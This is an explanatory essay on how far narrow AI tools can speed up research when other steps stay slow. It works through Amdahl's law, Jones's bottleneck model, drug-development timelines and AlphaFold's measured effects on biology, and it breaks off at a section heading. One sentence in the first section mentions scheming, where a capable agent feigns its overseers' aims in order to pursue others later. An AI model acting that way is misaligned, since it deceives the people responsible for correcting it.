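# How much narrow AI tools can speed up research when other steps stay slow

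## Research as a chain of steps and the place of narrow AI tools in it

Narrow AI tools are programs that carry out one step of scientific work, such as predicting the shape of a protein or searching for a proof, often far faster than people can. A research project has many other steps, and most of them still take about as long as before. How much a tool speeds up the whole project therefore depends on what share of the project's time used to go into the step it performs. Computer engineers call this principle Amdahl's law, and economists and biologists have recently applied it to AI in science. It matters for forecasts of scientific progress and for the hope in AI safety that narrow tools could bring much of the scientific benefit of AI without the dangers of systems that run whole projects by themselves.

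### One drug from question to approval

The leukaemia drug imatinib is a good first example because its history is long and complete. *From fatal disease to functional cure* (Hochhaus, Talpaz and colleagues, 2026) traces it back to 1960, when Peter Nowell and David Hungerford noticed an abnormally short chromosome in cells from patients with chronic myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer that then killed most patients within ten years. Later work showed that two chromosomes had swapped material, fusing two genes, and that the fused gene produced an overactive enzyme called a tyrosine kinase. Many researchers still doubted that this enzyme caused the disease until 1990, when experiments in mice showed that the fused gene alone was enough to produce leukaemia.

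Drug makers then needed a molecule that could block this one enzyme without blocking the body's other tyrosine kinases, about 90 in all. Some specialists thought this was impossible. A team at the company Ciba-Geigy screened thousands of compounds, found a starting molecule, made hundreds of variants and picked a few for testing. The oncologist Brian Druker showed that one of them killed cells with the fused gene but not cells without it. The first trial in patients began in June 1998. Of the 54 patients who took 300 mg or more, 53 saw their blood counts return to normal. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the drug in May 2001 after a review of less than three months, a record at the time.

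Most projects contain the same steps in some form: choosing the question, proposing an answer, generating candidates (molecules, for imatinib), designing the test, running it, interpreting the results, getting the work reviewed, and coordinating the people involved. Coordination is easy to overlook because it runs alongside the other steps. For imatinib, it included bringing a company's chemists together with a hospital doctor who had the right patients, and later spending seven months enrolling 1,000 people in a comparative trial.

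Other writers divide research into different steps. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) uses four stages (question, idea, design and testing). *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) lists nine tasks for biomedicine and counts ethics approval as a separate task. Eight of the nine are mainly thinking or paperwork, and only running the experiment is physical. But the experiment may take longer than the other eight tasks combined, so the number of tasks of each kind is a poor guide to how much time they take.

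Real projects also return to earlier steps. *Past, present, and future of Bcr-Abl inhibitors* describes how fixing one problem with imatinib led to another. An early version inhibited the right enzyme but dissolved poorly in water. Adding a chemical group made it more soluble but would have left a fragment in the molecule that could cause mutations, so the chemists changed the structure again. After the drug was approved, some patients relapsed because their cancer cells had acquired new mutations in the enzyme. Researchers went back to generating candidates, and two successor drugs reached patients in 2006 and 2007.

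Sometimes the steps happen in reverse order. In *Does the pursuit of scientific excellence serve or hamper translational medical research*, Bunce, Khanim and Drayson (2022) recall that doctors in Shanghai gave a leukaemia patient all-trans retinoic acid, a skin medicine, in 1985. Biologists worked out why it helped about six years later. A chain of steps is therefore a simplification, but it is usable as long as each step's time includes all its repetitions. If a project tests molecules in ten rounds, the testing time is the total for all ten.

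### Narrow tools and broadly capable agents

A narrow tool is an AI system that does one well-defined research step and does not plan or pursue a project. A structure predictor such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold takes a protein's amino acid sequence and predicts the protein's three-dimensional shape. A theorem prover takes a mathematical statement in a formal language and searches for a proof that a computer can check line by line. A screening model predicts which molecules or materials in a long list have a wanted property, such as binding to a certain protein, so that chemists need to make and test only the most promising ones.

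An AI tool is narrow if it handles a limited range of tasks, however well it performs them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats the company's AlphaFold as superhuman at its single task, meaning more accurate than the most capable scientists.

A broadly capable agent is an AI system that can plan and carry out most of the thinking steps of a project, using other tools as needed. Hebenstreit and colleagues note that general-purpose models can operate specialised AI programs and laboratory robots, so an agent might use a structure predictor much as a biologist does.

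Researchers used narrow AI tools for two steps in developing rentosertib, an experimental drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024), in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, report that the company Insilico Medicine used one AI platform to rank proteins as possible targets, and an enzyme called TNIK came first. A second platform generated molecules to fit a pocket of that enzyme. The researchers chose the pocket and set conditions on how a molecule should sit in it. Chemists then made and tested the molecules, and people decided what to do after each result. The first molecules bound tightly, but they dissolved poorly and liver preparations broke them down too fast, so the team redesigned them further.

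Many systems fall between the two definitions. The "Levels of AGI" scheme, a widely used classification by Morris and colleagues, calls a system narrow if it handles "a clearly scoped task or set of tasks", but "set of tasks" is open to interpretation. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" column between narrow and general, for systems that manage diverse and complex tasks in several domains. Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and Robin, a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, probably belong there. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, describes both as systems that generate hypotheses, propose experiments and analyse data. They therefore cover several thinking steps, while people still do the laboratory work. A general language model used only to summarise papers is also hard to classify, because it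 has broad abilities but a narrow job. Estimates of speed depend on the job, though the abilities may matter more for safety.

### What "faster" means

Calendar time is how long one project takes from start to finish, and throughput is how many projects a laboratory or field finishes per year. A tool can improve one with little effect on the other.

An automated chemistry system described in the review by Hebenstreit and colleagues handled 16 samples in parallel and completed 688 experiments in eight days. Each experiment would have taken an estimated half day by hand, so the system was roughly 40 times faster. Nearly all of that gain was in throughput. The experiments made up 43 batches, and if the machine ran day and night, each batch took about four and a half hours, which is close to half a working day. A chemist waiting for one particular result would have waited about as long as before.

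Computer scientists had a similar disagreement. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which models human effort in work with AI, contrasts Amdahl's law with John Gustafson's 1988 reply to it. Amdahl's law describes how much sooner a fixed problem can be finished, while Gustafson argued that people with more computing power take on more work in the same time. Both are right, but one is about speed and the other is about the amount of work done. A patient with a fatal disease needs a treatment sooner, whereas a company with a hundred untested ideas may be content to test more of them in the same time.

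Even comparisons of calendar time need care, because the ratio depends on which hours are counted. The same review reports that an AI system called BioResearcher sped up a cycle of purely computational research by 150 to 300 times, finishing in about eight hours what takes people 7 to 14 weeks. That ratio counts all 168 hours of each week. With a 40-hour week, the speedup would still be 35 to 70 times.

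Steps can also overlap. The large comparative trial of imatinib opened in June 2000, almost a year before the drug's first approval. When steps overlap, the length of the project depends on the critical path, the longest sequence of steps that must wait for one another. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) makes this point about computer hardware design, where producing a step's output sooner saves no calendar time if it was already available before a compulsory review.

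A research speedup can only be measured against a specific goal. In his model of AI in research, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*) allows the goal to be as narrow as determining a protein's structure, somewhat broader, like a new drug for a specific cancer, or as broad as longer life for the population. Each goal has its own chain of steps. A structure predictor does most of what is needed to determine the structure, but that is only one early step towards a drug. Researchers must also find out which mutation drives the cancer and what the protein does, discover a compound that disrupts it without serious side effects, and test that compound in cells, animals and people. Jones therefore judges that AlphaFold's very large gain on its own task has not sped up drug design very much. Longer life is harder still, because the failure of any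 one of several organ systems can kill, and a cure for one disease leaves people exposed to the rest.

Research that needs no laboratory can still have large steps left after AI automates others. Research on computer systems, such as databases and networks, needs no animals, patients or chemicals. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) surveyed 31 PhD students in the field about where their time went. They reported spending 21.5 percent of it designing algorithms and 20.1 percent evaluating them. The paper proposes to automate these two stages, which leaves about 58 percent of the effort in other stages, such as formulating the problem and building a framework in which to test solutions. The sample is small and comes from one university.

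### Amdahl's argument

Speeding up a step that takes a tenth of a project's time can save at most a tenth of that time, so a ten-year project would still take at least nine years. Blekhman applies this to reading the literature and forming hypotheses. If those take up 5 percent of a project, doing them a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5 percent.

The idea comes from a short 1967 paper by Gene Amdahl, an engineer at IBM, who was arguing against the view that the future of computing lay in joining many processors together. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40 percent of the instructions in ordinary computing jobs went on "data management housekeeping". This work seemed to have to run in sequence, so extra processors would not speed it up. Special-purpose machines might cut the housekeeping by a factor of two, though hardly by three, and even then it would limit the gain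 from parallel processing to between five and seven times. The paper has no equations; the formula now named after Amdahl is a later expression of his reasoning. He concluded that effort spent on the parallel part is wasted unless the sequential part improves at nearly the same rate.

Rentosertib allows a rough check on a real project. Insilico Medicine's *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug* reports that the company identified the target in 2019 and chose its candidate molecule 18 months later, in February 2021. The candidate then went through further animal studies, small safety trials in volunteers, and a trial in 71 patients that ended in August 2024. This last trial ran at 22 sites and took nine months to enrol its patients, according to Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF*. In July 2026 the company announced the start of the Phase III trial, which is to treat 320 patients for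 52 weeks (Insilico Medicine, 2026). Getting from candidate to Phase III therefore took almost five and a half years, compared with 18 months for the stage that used AI design.

The company puts the usual time for early discovery at two and a half to four years. If discovery had taken four years and the later steps had taken as long as they did, the project would have reached Phase III in about 9.4 years instead of 6.9. Discovery was therefore about 2.7 times faster, and the project as a whole about 1.4 times faster. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a longer baseline for discovery, five to six years, which would raise the overall figure to between 1.5 and 1.7. With either baseline, saving two and a half years or more is a real gain for patients, but the overall speedup is much smaller than the speedup in discovery. It will shrink further by the time the last trial's results are in.

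This arithmetic assumes that the other steps stay the same, but a tool can also shorten or remove them. If a better molecule spares a company one failed trial, the tool has saved years outside the molecule design step. A prediction good enough to replace an experiment removes that step entirely. Whether tools have had these effects has to be checked against the evidence in each field.

How much narrow tools can speed up research depends on how large the remaining steps are for a given goal and field, and on who or what could speed those steps up. Amdahl conceded that engineers had overcome one bottleneck after another in the past. The slow steps of research may also become faster through further narrow tools, robots, quicker regulators and funders, or broadly capable agents. Such agents would bring their own risk, which researchers call scheming, that a capable system pretends to share its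 overseers' aims in order to pursue others later.

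## The formulas for how slow steps limit the overall speedup

### Adding up the times

Suppose a project used to take a total time T, and the steps that a tool speeds up took a fraction p of it. This fraction is the accelerated share. The other steps took (1 − p)T and still do. If the tool makes its own steps k times faster (the local speedup), they now take pT/k. The overall speedup S is the old total time divided by the new one, and T cancels out:

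S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

As k grows, p/k shrinks towards zero and S rises towards a ceiling:

ceiling = 1 / (1 − p)

| Accelerated share p | Overall speedup if k = 10 | Ceiling (k infinite) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 0.3 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 10 |

Making a step ten times faster removes 90 percent of its time, so even an infinitely fast tool could save only the remaining 10 percent. Saving that remainder makes a large difference only when the other steps take very little time, as in the bottom row. To finish a whole project ten times sooner, the tool would have to be infinitely fast if the accelerated share is 0.9, and 19 times faster if the share is 0.95.

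Amdahl's range of five to seven times follows from the same formula. If 40 percent of the work is sequential, the maximum speedup is 2.5 times. Halving the sequential work raises the maximum to 5, and cutting it to a third, which he thought hardly possible, would raise it to 7.5.

The formula extends to several steps with different speedups. Each step's share of the original time is divided by that step's speedup, and the overall speedup is one over the sum of the results. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) gives this general version and points out that it is a weighted harmonic mean, the kind of average that applies to speeds over a fixed distance. A driver who covers half of a route at 30 km/h and the other half at 60 km/h averages 40 km/h, not 45, because the slow half takes more of the time. If the second half took no time, the average would be 60 km/h, twice the speed of driving the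 whole way at 30, which matches the speedup of 2 in the table for p = 0.5.

The shares in the formula must be shares of the time the project would take without the tool. In a laboratory that already uses the tool, the accelerated step can look negligible. For example, if the step now takes 5 days of a 100-day project and the tool made it ten times faster, the project would have taken 95 + 50 = 145 days without the tool. The step's original share was therefore about a third, and the overall speedup is 1.45. Using the current share of 5 percent would incorrectly give a speedup of 1.05.

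### What the formula takes for granted

This derivation assumes that the project has a fixed list of steps, that each step starts only after the previous one ends, and that the steps the tool doesn't speed up keep the same content and length. Real research sometimes violates each of these assumptions, which can make the true speedup smaller or larger.

When steps overlap, only time on the critical path affects how long the project takes. If a team spends six months working out a protein's structure while a colleague spends five months breeding the mice for the next experiment, an instant structure prediction saves only one month, because the experiment still has to wait for the mice. *Between Spark and Silicon* notes that overlapping generation and checking can itself shorten a hardware project, even if the total amount of work stays the same.

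A faster step can also make the others slower. In chip design, an AI agent may generate more design variants than the testing machines and engineers can check. Fewer changes then get through, even though more are proposed. The queue stays manageable only if less checking work arrives each week than the checkers can do, so a laboratory with a very fast generator needs a way to discard most of the generator's output with little effort.

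The outlook is better when a change in method shrinks a step that the tool does not perform. *Between Spark and Silicon* uses an invented project of 100 time units, with 20 for generating a design, 10 for coordination and review, and 70 for checking. Making generation 20 times faster cuts the total to 81 units, a speedup of 1.23. If engineers can also show that three quarters of the earlier checks remain valid after a change, and take 4 units to produce the records needed to show it, the total falls to 32.5 units and the speedup is 3.1. But if a change affects the whole chip and every check has to run again, the record-keeping saves no time and the speedup drops to 1.18. In this example, there is much more to gain from shortening the step that takes 70 percent of the time than the one that takes 20 percent.

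The number of steps may also grow. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall on particle physics, where computers took over enormous calculations but people's share of the important tasks stayed high. New instruments tend to create new work for people, such as deciding what to do with the data.

### Jones's model and the bottleneck parameter

Amdahl's formula is about time. Jones built his model to also account for how research groups choose to spend money and how much the steps of research depend on one another, which may vary by field. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) reduced the model to three questions about any field: what share of the research tasks AI can do, how good it is at those tasks, and how much overall progress depends on every task going well.

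The third question is the hardest to quantify. Jones uses a generalized mean, a formula that can produce many kinds of average. It raises each task's output to the power θ, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/θ. The bottleneck parameter θ determines how much the weakest task counts. The table shows what happens with two equally important tasks when one has an output of 1 and the other improves from 1 to 100.

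| θ | Kind of average | Average of 1 and 100 | Limit if the second task improves forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | arithmetic | 50.5 | none |
| 0 | geometric | 10 | none |
| −1/2 | (no common name) | 3.3 | 4 |
| −1 | harmonic | 1.98 | 2 |
| −∞ | the smaller number | 1 | 1 |

With θ = 1 there are no bottlenecks, and excellent work on one task makes up for mediocre work on another. With any negative θ the overall speedup has a limit, which gets lower as θ falls. Jones assumes that θ is negative in research, which also means that complete failure at one task reduces total output to zero. Amdahl's law is the case θ = −1. That value follows from adding up the times when a project's steps run one after another, but for progress in a whole field θ has to be estimated from data.

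### Why moving money raises the limit

In Jones's model, a laboratory or company divides a fixed budget between tasks to make progress as fast as possible. People do some tasks and machines do others, where machines include AI but also microscopes and particle accelerators. Suppose that θ = −1, that machines take a third of the spending, and that they then become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do.

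The calculation resembles Amdahl's, with spending in place of time. In a harmonic mean, the total depends on the sum of one over each task's output, just as total time in Amdahl's law is the sum of the times for each step. When θ = −1 and the laboratory divides its budget optimally, each task's share of that sum equals its share of spending. The machine tasks therefore account for a third of the sum. If they become infinitely productive, only the other two thirds remains, and progress is 1/(2/3) = 1.5 times as fast, which is Amdahl's ceiling for p = 1/3.

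But the laboratory can also move the third of its budget that it spent on the now-free tasks to the remaining tasks. Their funding rises from two thirds of the budget to all of it, again a factor of 1.5. If 1.5 times as much money buys 1.5 times as much work, progress becomes 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as fast, which is Jones's result. For θ = −1, his limit is the square of Amdahl's ceiling, calculated with the share of spending instead of the share of time.

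The second factor of 1.5 depends on whether money can buy what is missing. A company with more money can hire more chemists or test more compounds, but it cannot shorten the 52 weeks for which each patient takes rentosertib in the Phase III trial, because the trial is meant to show what happens over that period. Larger teams also spend more time coordinating. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites Brooks's law from software engineering, which says that adding people to a late project increases the communication burden with the square of their number. Jones's figure of 2.25 is a limit on progress per dollar in a field where people can use the money well. For the calendar time of a single project that must wait for its slowest steps, 1.5 is more accurate.

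A task's share of spending can also differ greatly from its share of time. Waiting for a regulator's decision may take many months but cost a company little, while a week at a particle accelerator is expensive. Putting budget shares into Amdahl's formula may therefore give the wrong speedup, even if the formula and the budget are both correct.

### Better machines or more tasks

Jones takes the figure of one third from American and OECD statistics, in which wages make up about two thirds of research spending. He warns that much of the rest pays for buildings and materials, which AI cannot easily replace. So he also calculates that if AI does only half of the machine tasks and the other half stays unchanged, infinitely good AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.44.

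His larger results come from letting AI take over tasks that people do now. The table applies the squaring rule to his main cases, which all assume θ = −1, a machine share of one third, and AI that is infinitely productive at the tasks it does.

| What becomes infinitely productive | Share of spending freed | Limit with fixed budgets | Limit after moving the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the machine tasks | 1/6 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
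| All machine tasks | 1/3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 2 | 4 |
| All machine tasks and 50% of human tasks | 2/3 | 3 | 9 |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 14/15 | 15 | 225 |

As more tasks are automated, progress speeds up slowly at first and then very quickly, because the last remaining tasks limit the overall pace. Jones counts a speedup as transformative if it is at least tenfold. Reaching that requires automating about 53 percent of the human tasks, so automating half falls just short, however good the machines are.

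Above it, taking on more tasks speeds up research far more than doing the same tasks better. If AI takes over 60 percent of human tasks, machines have to become about 100 times more productive to reach a tenfold speedup, but if it takes over 80 percent, 10 times is enough. These two figures also assume that machines do half of all research tasks today. On the same assumption, handing every remaining human task to machines, at their present advantage over people, would speed up progress by only 2.25 times, so a tenfold speedup needs better machines as well as wide coverage.

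The most striking entries in the table depend on every machine task becoming infinitely productive, including those done by telescopes and centrifuges. If only half of them do, as in the top row, then under the squaring rule, taking over 90 percent of human tasks would speed up progress by at most 18 times instead of 225. The threshold for a tenfold speedup would rise from 53 to about 78 percent of human tasks. These smaller speedups are more realistic for any field that needs a lot of equipment.

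These multiples all describe the initial speed of progress. Later gains will be smaller if discoveries get harder as knowledge accumulates, which Jones thinks the evidence supports for economic growth and computer chips. Even so, the lowest figure in the table is a large gain by historical standards. Raising productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year multiplies it by 1.44, and Jones calculates that 150 years at the higher rate would make people about 50 times richer than today. At the lower rate, they would be about 15 times richer. But speeding up the whole economy would face further bottlenecks between industries.

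### How well anyone knows θ

Small changes in θ change these results a lot. With θ = −1/2, infinitely productive machines could speed up progress by a factor of 3.4 instead of 2.25, and the threshold for a tenfold speedup would fall from 53 to about 30 percent of human tasks. With θ = −2, the limit would be 1.8 and the threshold about 68 percent.

The main evidence for a value near −1 is a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, *Decoding Team and Individual Impact in Science and Invention*. They fitted a formula like the generalized mean to data from hundreds of scientific and technical fields to see how research results depend on inputs. Jones reports that θ was negative in every field, with a median of about −1.

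That study, though, compared people rather than machines, so its data show how much a weaker colleague holds back a stronger one. A slow clinical trial may not hold back a fast structure predictor to the same degree, because colleagues can cover for one another, read each other's drafts and swap tasks, whereas nobody can cover for an unfinished trial. Jones acknowledges the difference in a footnote and says that the same analytic principles apply. That is a fair defence of the method, but the number may not apply to AI tools.

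He also argues from history. Inverting one of the large matrices that economists now use in statistics would take him a lifetime by hand but takes his computer a minute, yet economics has not sped up by anything like that factor. Telescopes and microscopes have vastly improved on the human eye, and the sciences that use them still progress at an ordinary pace. This is good evidence that research has bottlenecks, but it is consistent with both θ = −1/2 and θ = −2, because a vast improvement in one task has a modest effect in both cases.

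Researchers could test this directly by deliberately changing how well some tasks are done and measuring how much the overall result suffers. Jones points to PaperBench, a benchmark in which AI systems try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers and the work is divided into 8,316 separately graded tasks. Until someone runs such a test for AI tools in laboratory science, −1 is a reasonable central guess and the exact thresholds deserve little weight.

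### When productivities multiply

Agrawal and colleagues use a formula with no such limit built in. They describe scientific productivity as the product of four terms, one for each of their stages (question, idea, design and testing):

productivity = α × β × γ × δ

If any one of the four terms doubles, the product doubles, however small the other three are. A tool that made the design stage ten times more productive would therefore make science ten times more productive. The paper says that a bottleneck at any stage can lower output, and a small value of any term does lower the product. But a large value of another term can fully make up for it, which never happens in Amdahl's formula.

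The definitions of the model's terms limit how far most of them can rise. The term α is the probability that a research team comes up with a question in a given period. The probability that it then finds an idea worth pursuing is roughly βA, where A is the stock of existing knowledge. The term γ is the probability that a test of a candidate, such as a molecule, succeeds. None of these probabilities can exceed 1. Only δ, the number of tests a scientist can perform per unit of time, has no cap.

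The cap matters more when a larger share of candidates already works. Better predictions could in principle raise γ by a factor of 100,000 if one candidate in 100,000 works, but can at most double it if one in two works. The term for ideas levels off even earlier, because the simple product βA approximates the probability of finding an idea only when that probability is small. The full expression is 1 − e^(−βA). When βA is 0.1, raising β tenfold increases the probability only 6.6 times, from about 0.095 to 0.63.

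The product also measures output per scientist, so doubling it doesn't necessarily double total output. Suppose a team finds a question in half of all years and a workable idea for one question in five, so that it has something to test once every ten years on average. If one test in 100 succeeds and each scientist can do five tests a year, the team needs 20 scientists to complete an average search in a year, and it makes one discovery per decade. If a better design tool raises the success rate to one in 50, the team needs only ten scientists. Output per scientist has doubled, but the team still makes one discovery per decade. Agrawal and colleagues likewise say that gains in γ and δ work by reducing the size of the team. Total output doubles only if the other ten scientists can start a second team that finds questions and ideas just as easily. Finding questions or workable ideas more often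 would bring more discoveries from the same team.

Whether terms add or multiply depends largely on what happens after a failure. Suppose a team spends two years on design and then runs tests that take half a year each and have a one in ten chance of success. If a test fails, the team repeats only the test. On average it needs ten tests, which take five years, so the whole project takes seven. Doubling the chance of success cuts the testing to two and a half years and the project to four and a half, a speedup of about 1.6. Amdahl's formula applies here because the better odds shorten only one step. Chemists were in this position with imatinib, which they kept revising until it dissolved well and was safe.

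If a failure sends the team back to the beginning, the average work per success is the time per attempt divided by the chance of success. Suppose each attempt takes two years of design and six years of trials, and one attempt in ten succeeds. A success then takes an average of ten attempts and 80 years of work. Making design instantaneous reduces this to 60 years, a speedup of a third. Doubling the chance of success instead reduces it to 40 years, even though no step is faster. A large trial that fails and ends a drug project is close to this case. Failures that show up early take less than the full eight years, so better odds help less where most projects fail early.

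Amdahl's ceiling therefore applies to tools that make a step faster. A tool that improves the odds that a long trial succeeds can have a larger effect than its own step's share of the total time suggests. Agrawal and colleagues place AlphaFold and most of AI's other successes in science in the design stage, where the capped term γ applies. They expect the uncapped term δ to depend mainly on laboratory robots, and in medicine they expect clinical testing and regulation to hold it down.

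## What AlphaFold changed in biology and what it did not

Biology offers a good test of these formulas. Working out a protein's three-dimensional shape used to take months or years of laboratory work. In July 2021, AlphaFold's predicted shapes for hundreds of thousands of proteins became free to download. Public databases record much of what biologists did before and after, so economists can check how much the rest of research sped up.

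### From sequence to structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does and which molecules can bind to it. DNA sequencing reveals the order of the amino acids cheaply, but finding the shape used to require an experiment. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers grow crystals of the protein, fire X-rays at them in a specialised facility, and work out the structure from the resulting pattern. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) estimates that one structure cost about $100,000 or more and took months to years. In five decades, researchers had determined the structures of about 130,000 different proteins, less than 0.1 percent of those with known sequences. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports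 that even for human proteins, experimental structures covered only 17 percent of the amino acids.

AlphaFold2, the second version of Google DeepMind's program, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence and the sequences of related proteins, often from other species. The related sequences help because when two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one during evolution often goes along with a change in the other. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network that keeps two tables, one of the aligned sequences and one of every pair of amino acids, and repeatedly uses each to update the other. The design favours pairs that can fit together in space. For example, the distance from amino acid A to C cannot exceed the distance from A to B plus that from B to C. A second part of the network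 then places each amino acid in space, and the program runs its output through the network several more times to refine it.

AlphaFold2 predicts the position of every atom in a protein except hydrogen and gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. In a 2020 blind test against unpublished experimental structures, its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had an error of 2.8 ångströms. Biologists can use the confidence scores to judge which parts of a prediction to rely on, but the scores are sometimes wrong. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 proteins in which roughly 10 percent of the amino acids placed with very high confidence were clearly in the wrong position.

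Google DeepMind released AlphaFold and its first 365,000 predictions in July 2021, covering almost all human proteins. It added 560,000 more in December 2021, and by July 2022 the database held more than 200 million, covering nearly every known protein. For researchers willing to accept a prediction, getting a protein's structure now took almost no time. It was not yet clear how much of biologists' work had been held up by a lack of structures.

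### Why experiments on structure continued

Structural biologists kept depositing experimental structures at the same rate or slightly faster after AlphaFold2's release in July 2021. If predictions could replace experiments, the rate should have fallen. Hill and Stein measured it in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive in which researchers must deposit a structure if they want to publish it. After removing near-duplicates and Covid-19 proteins, they counted 61,638 structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024. The number of papers reporting structures also stayed the same or rose slightly, including in the leading journals *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science*. More than 60 percent of the structures deposited near the end of the period used data collected after AlphaFold2's release, so researchers were still running new experiments and not just finishing old projects.

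Part of the reason may be that specialists who trained for years in these experiments do not want to give them up. But experiments also answer questions that a prediction leaves open. AlphaFold2 usually predicts a protein's default shape, while a biologist may need the shape it takes when bound to a certain drug or in acid.

Predictions also made part of the experimental work easier. To turn an X-ray pattern into a structure, researchers usually start from the known structure of a similar protein and adjust it to fit the data, a method called molecular replacement. The two proteins must generally share at least 30 percent of their amino acids, so the method was often unavailable for new kinds of protein. Before AlphaFold2, crystallographers used it about 40 percentage points more often for proteins similar to one already solved than for other proteins. By early 2024 the gap was below ten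 points. When crystallographers used the method for a protein without a solved relative and named their starting model, it was an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time.

That saved time only in the last stage of the experiment, because researchers still had to grow the crystals and take them to an X-ray facility. Also, only 13 percent of the deposited structures lacked a similar solved protein, so even a large saving on those would have saved little time overall.

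Researchers who used AlphaFold2 submitted structures at a rate 45 to 49 percent higher than other structural biologists, according to *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), a report for the Innovation Growth Lab, a policy research group. The study used citations of AlphaFold2 as a sign that researchers were building on it. But individual users published only 2.5 percent more papers, and laboratories 5.1 percent more, though the laboratory figure was only marginally significant. Google DeepMind supported the study, but the Innovation Growth Lab kept control of the methods and conclusions.

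Amdahl's formula can explain such a gap. If structures came 1.47 times faster and papers only 1.025 to 1.05 times faster, producing structures would have taken 8 to 15 percent of the time behind a typical paper. This estimate is rough because a paper can contain several structures or none. It also assumes that AlphaFold2 caused both increases, which the study could not establish.

A 47 percent increase in the structures deposited by AlphaFold2 users would have raised the total for the whole field only slightly, because users were a minority. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) links 20.5 percent of the structures deposited in 2024 to papers that cite AlphaFold2. Without the increase, those 20.5 structures in every hundred would have been about 14, so the tool would have raised the total by only about 7 percent. A rise of that size, spread over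 three years, is hard to tell from ordinary variation.

The true effect may be smaller still. Hill and Stein cite research by Zhengyi Yu showing that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold2, so some of the difference probably existed before they adopted it. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier records but acknowledge that users may still have had more money or different priorities. Some of the users' gain may also have come from taking X-ray facility time or grants that other groups would have used.

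### More research on neglected proteins

Most biologists use protein structures without producing any. To find out whether free predictions changed these biologists' work, Hill and Stein used SwissProt, a database of about 570,000 proteins whose curators link each protein to the papers that add to knowledge about it. Only 8 percent of the proteins had an experimental structure before July 2021. Predictions added little for these proteins, which served as the comparison group. For the other 92 percent, most of the structural information was new. Hill and Stein counted the papers on each protein from 2017 to 2024, excluding papers about structures themselves, and compared how the counts changed in the two groups.

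Before AlphaFold2, research on solved and unsolved proteins had followed similar trends. Relative to research on the solved proteins, research on the previously unsolved ones was 16 to 25 percent higher from 2022 on than before, depending on how papers about several proteins are counted. By 2024 the increase had reached 35 to 40 percent. It was present in research on what proteins do, when cells make them, how they interact and what part they play in disease. Papers on unsolved proteins also cited AlphaFold2 about 50 percent more often than papers on solved ones, which suggests that its predictions caused much of the increase. When Hill and Stein also counted a protein as solved if it had even a distant solved relative, the average effect shrank to between 7 and 17 percent.

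These increases are relative to solved proteins. The number of recorded papers per protein fell in both groups after 2021, by about 39 percent for solved proteins and 26 percent for unsolved ones when a paper on several proteins is divided among those proteins. Much of that fall is probably because curators need time to work through new papers. The comparison therefore shows that attention shifted toward unsolved proteins, but not whether biologists did more research overall.

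The data allow a rough estimate of how large an overall gain could be. On the same count, unsolved proteins accounted for about 44 percent of the papers from 2017 to 2020, and research on them later rose by 22 percent relative to solved proteins. If all of that increase was additional work, total output would be about 10 percent higher than without AlphaFold2. If it all replaced research on solved proteins, total output would be unchanged and the share of papers on unsolved proteins would have risen to about 49 percent.

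Sun and colleagues tested more directly whether attention had spread. They grouped the structures in the Protein Data Bank into families by sequence similarity and counted a structure as novel if no one had deposited a member of its family more than a year earlier. The share of novel structures had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline stopped after AlphaFold2's release, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 percentage points above the old trend.

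Laboratories were also reopening after the pandemic in those years, and other AI models for proteins were appearing. But the decline stopped mainly among proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts with high confidence, and a general recovery of laboratory work would not have been concentrated in those proteins. Sun and colleagues also found that papers citing AlphaFold2 covered 38 percent more novel proteins than other papers. This is weaker evidence, because anyone studying a protein without an experimental structure has more reason to cite a prediction.

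On the whole, experimenters seem to have moved towards proteins that had a good prediction but no experimental structure. Hill and Stein found little sign across the field that biologists were leaving well-predicted proteins to AlphaFold2 and experimenting on the rest. The average confidence score of the proteins that researchers solved by experiment fell by only about one point. However, they cite a study by Jerry Qian that found a shift away from well-predicted proteins within narrow classes of protein.

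The shift also reached biomedical papers that use structures for other purposes. Sun and colleagues estimate that by 2025, the share of these papers on genes that had no experimental structure was 5.6 percentage points above its earlier trend. The share on human genes that earlier research had identified as understudied was 3.2 points above trend. They think AlphaFold2 had this effect because it adds most where biologists have the least existing information. Molecular replacement with experimental structures had the opposite effect because it helped most with proteins closely related to those already solved.

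### What remained to be done in one project

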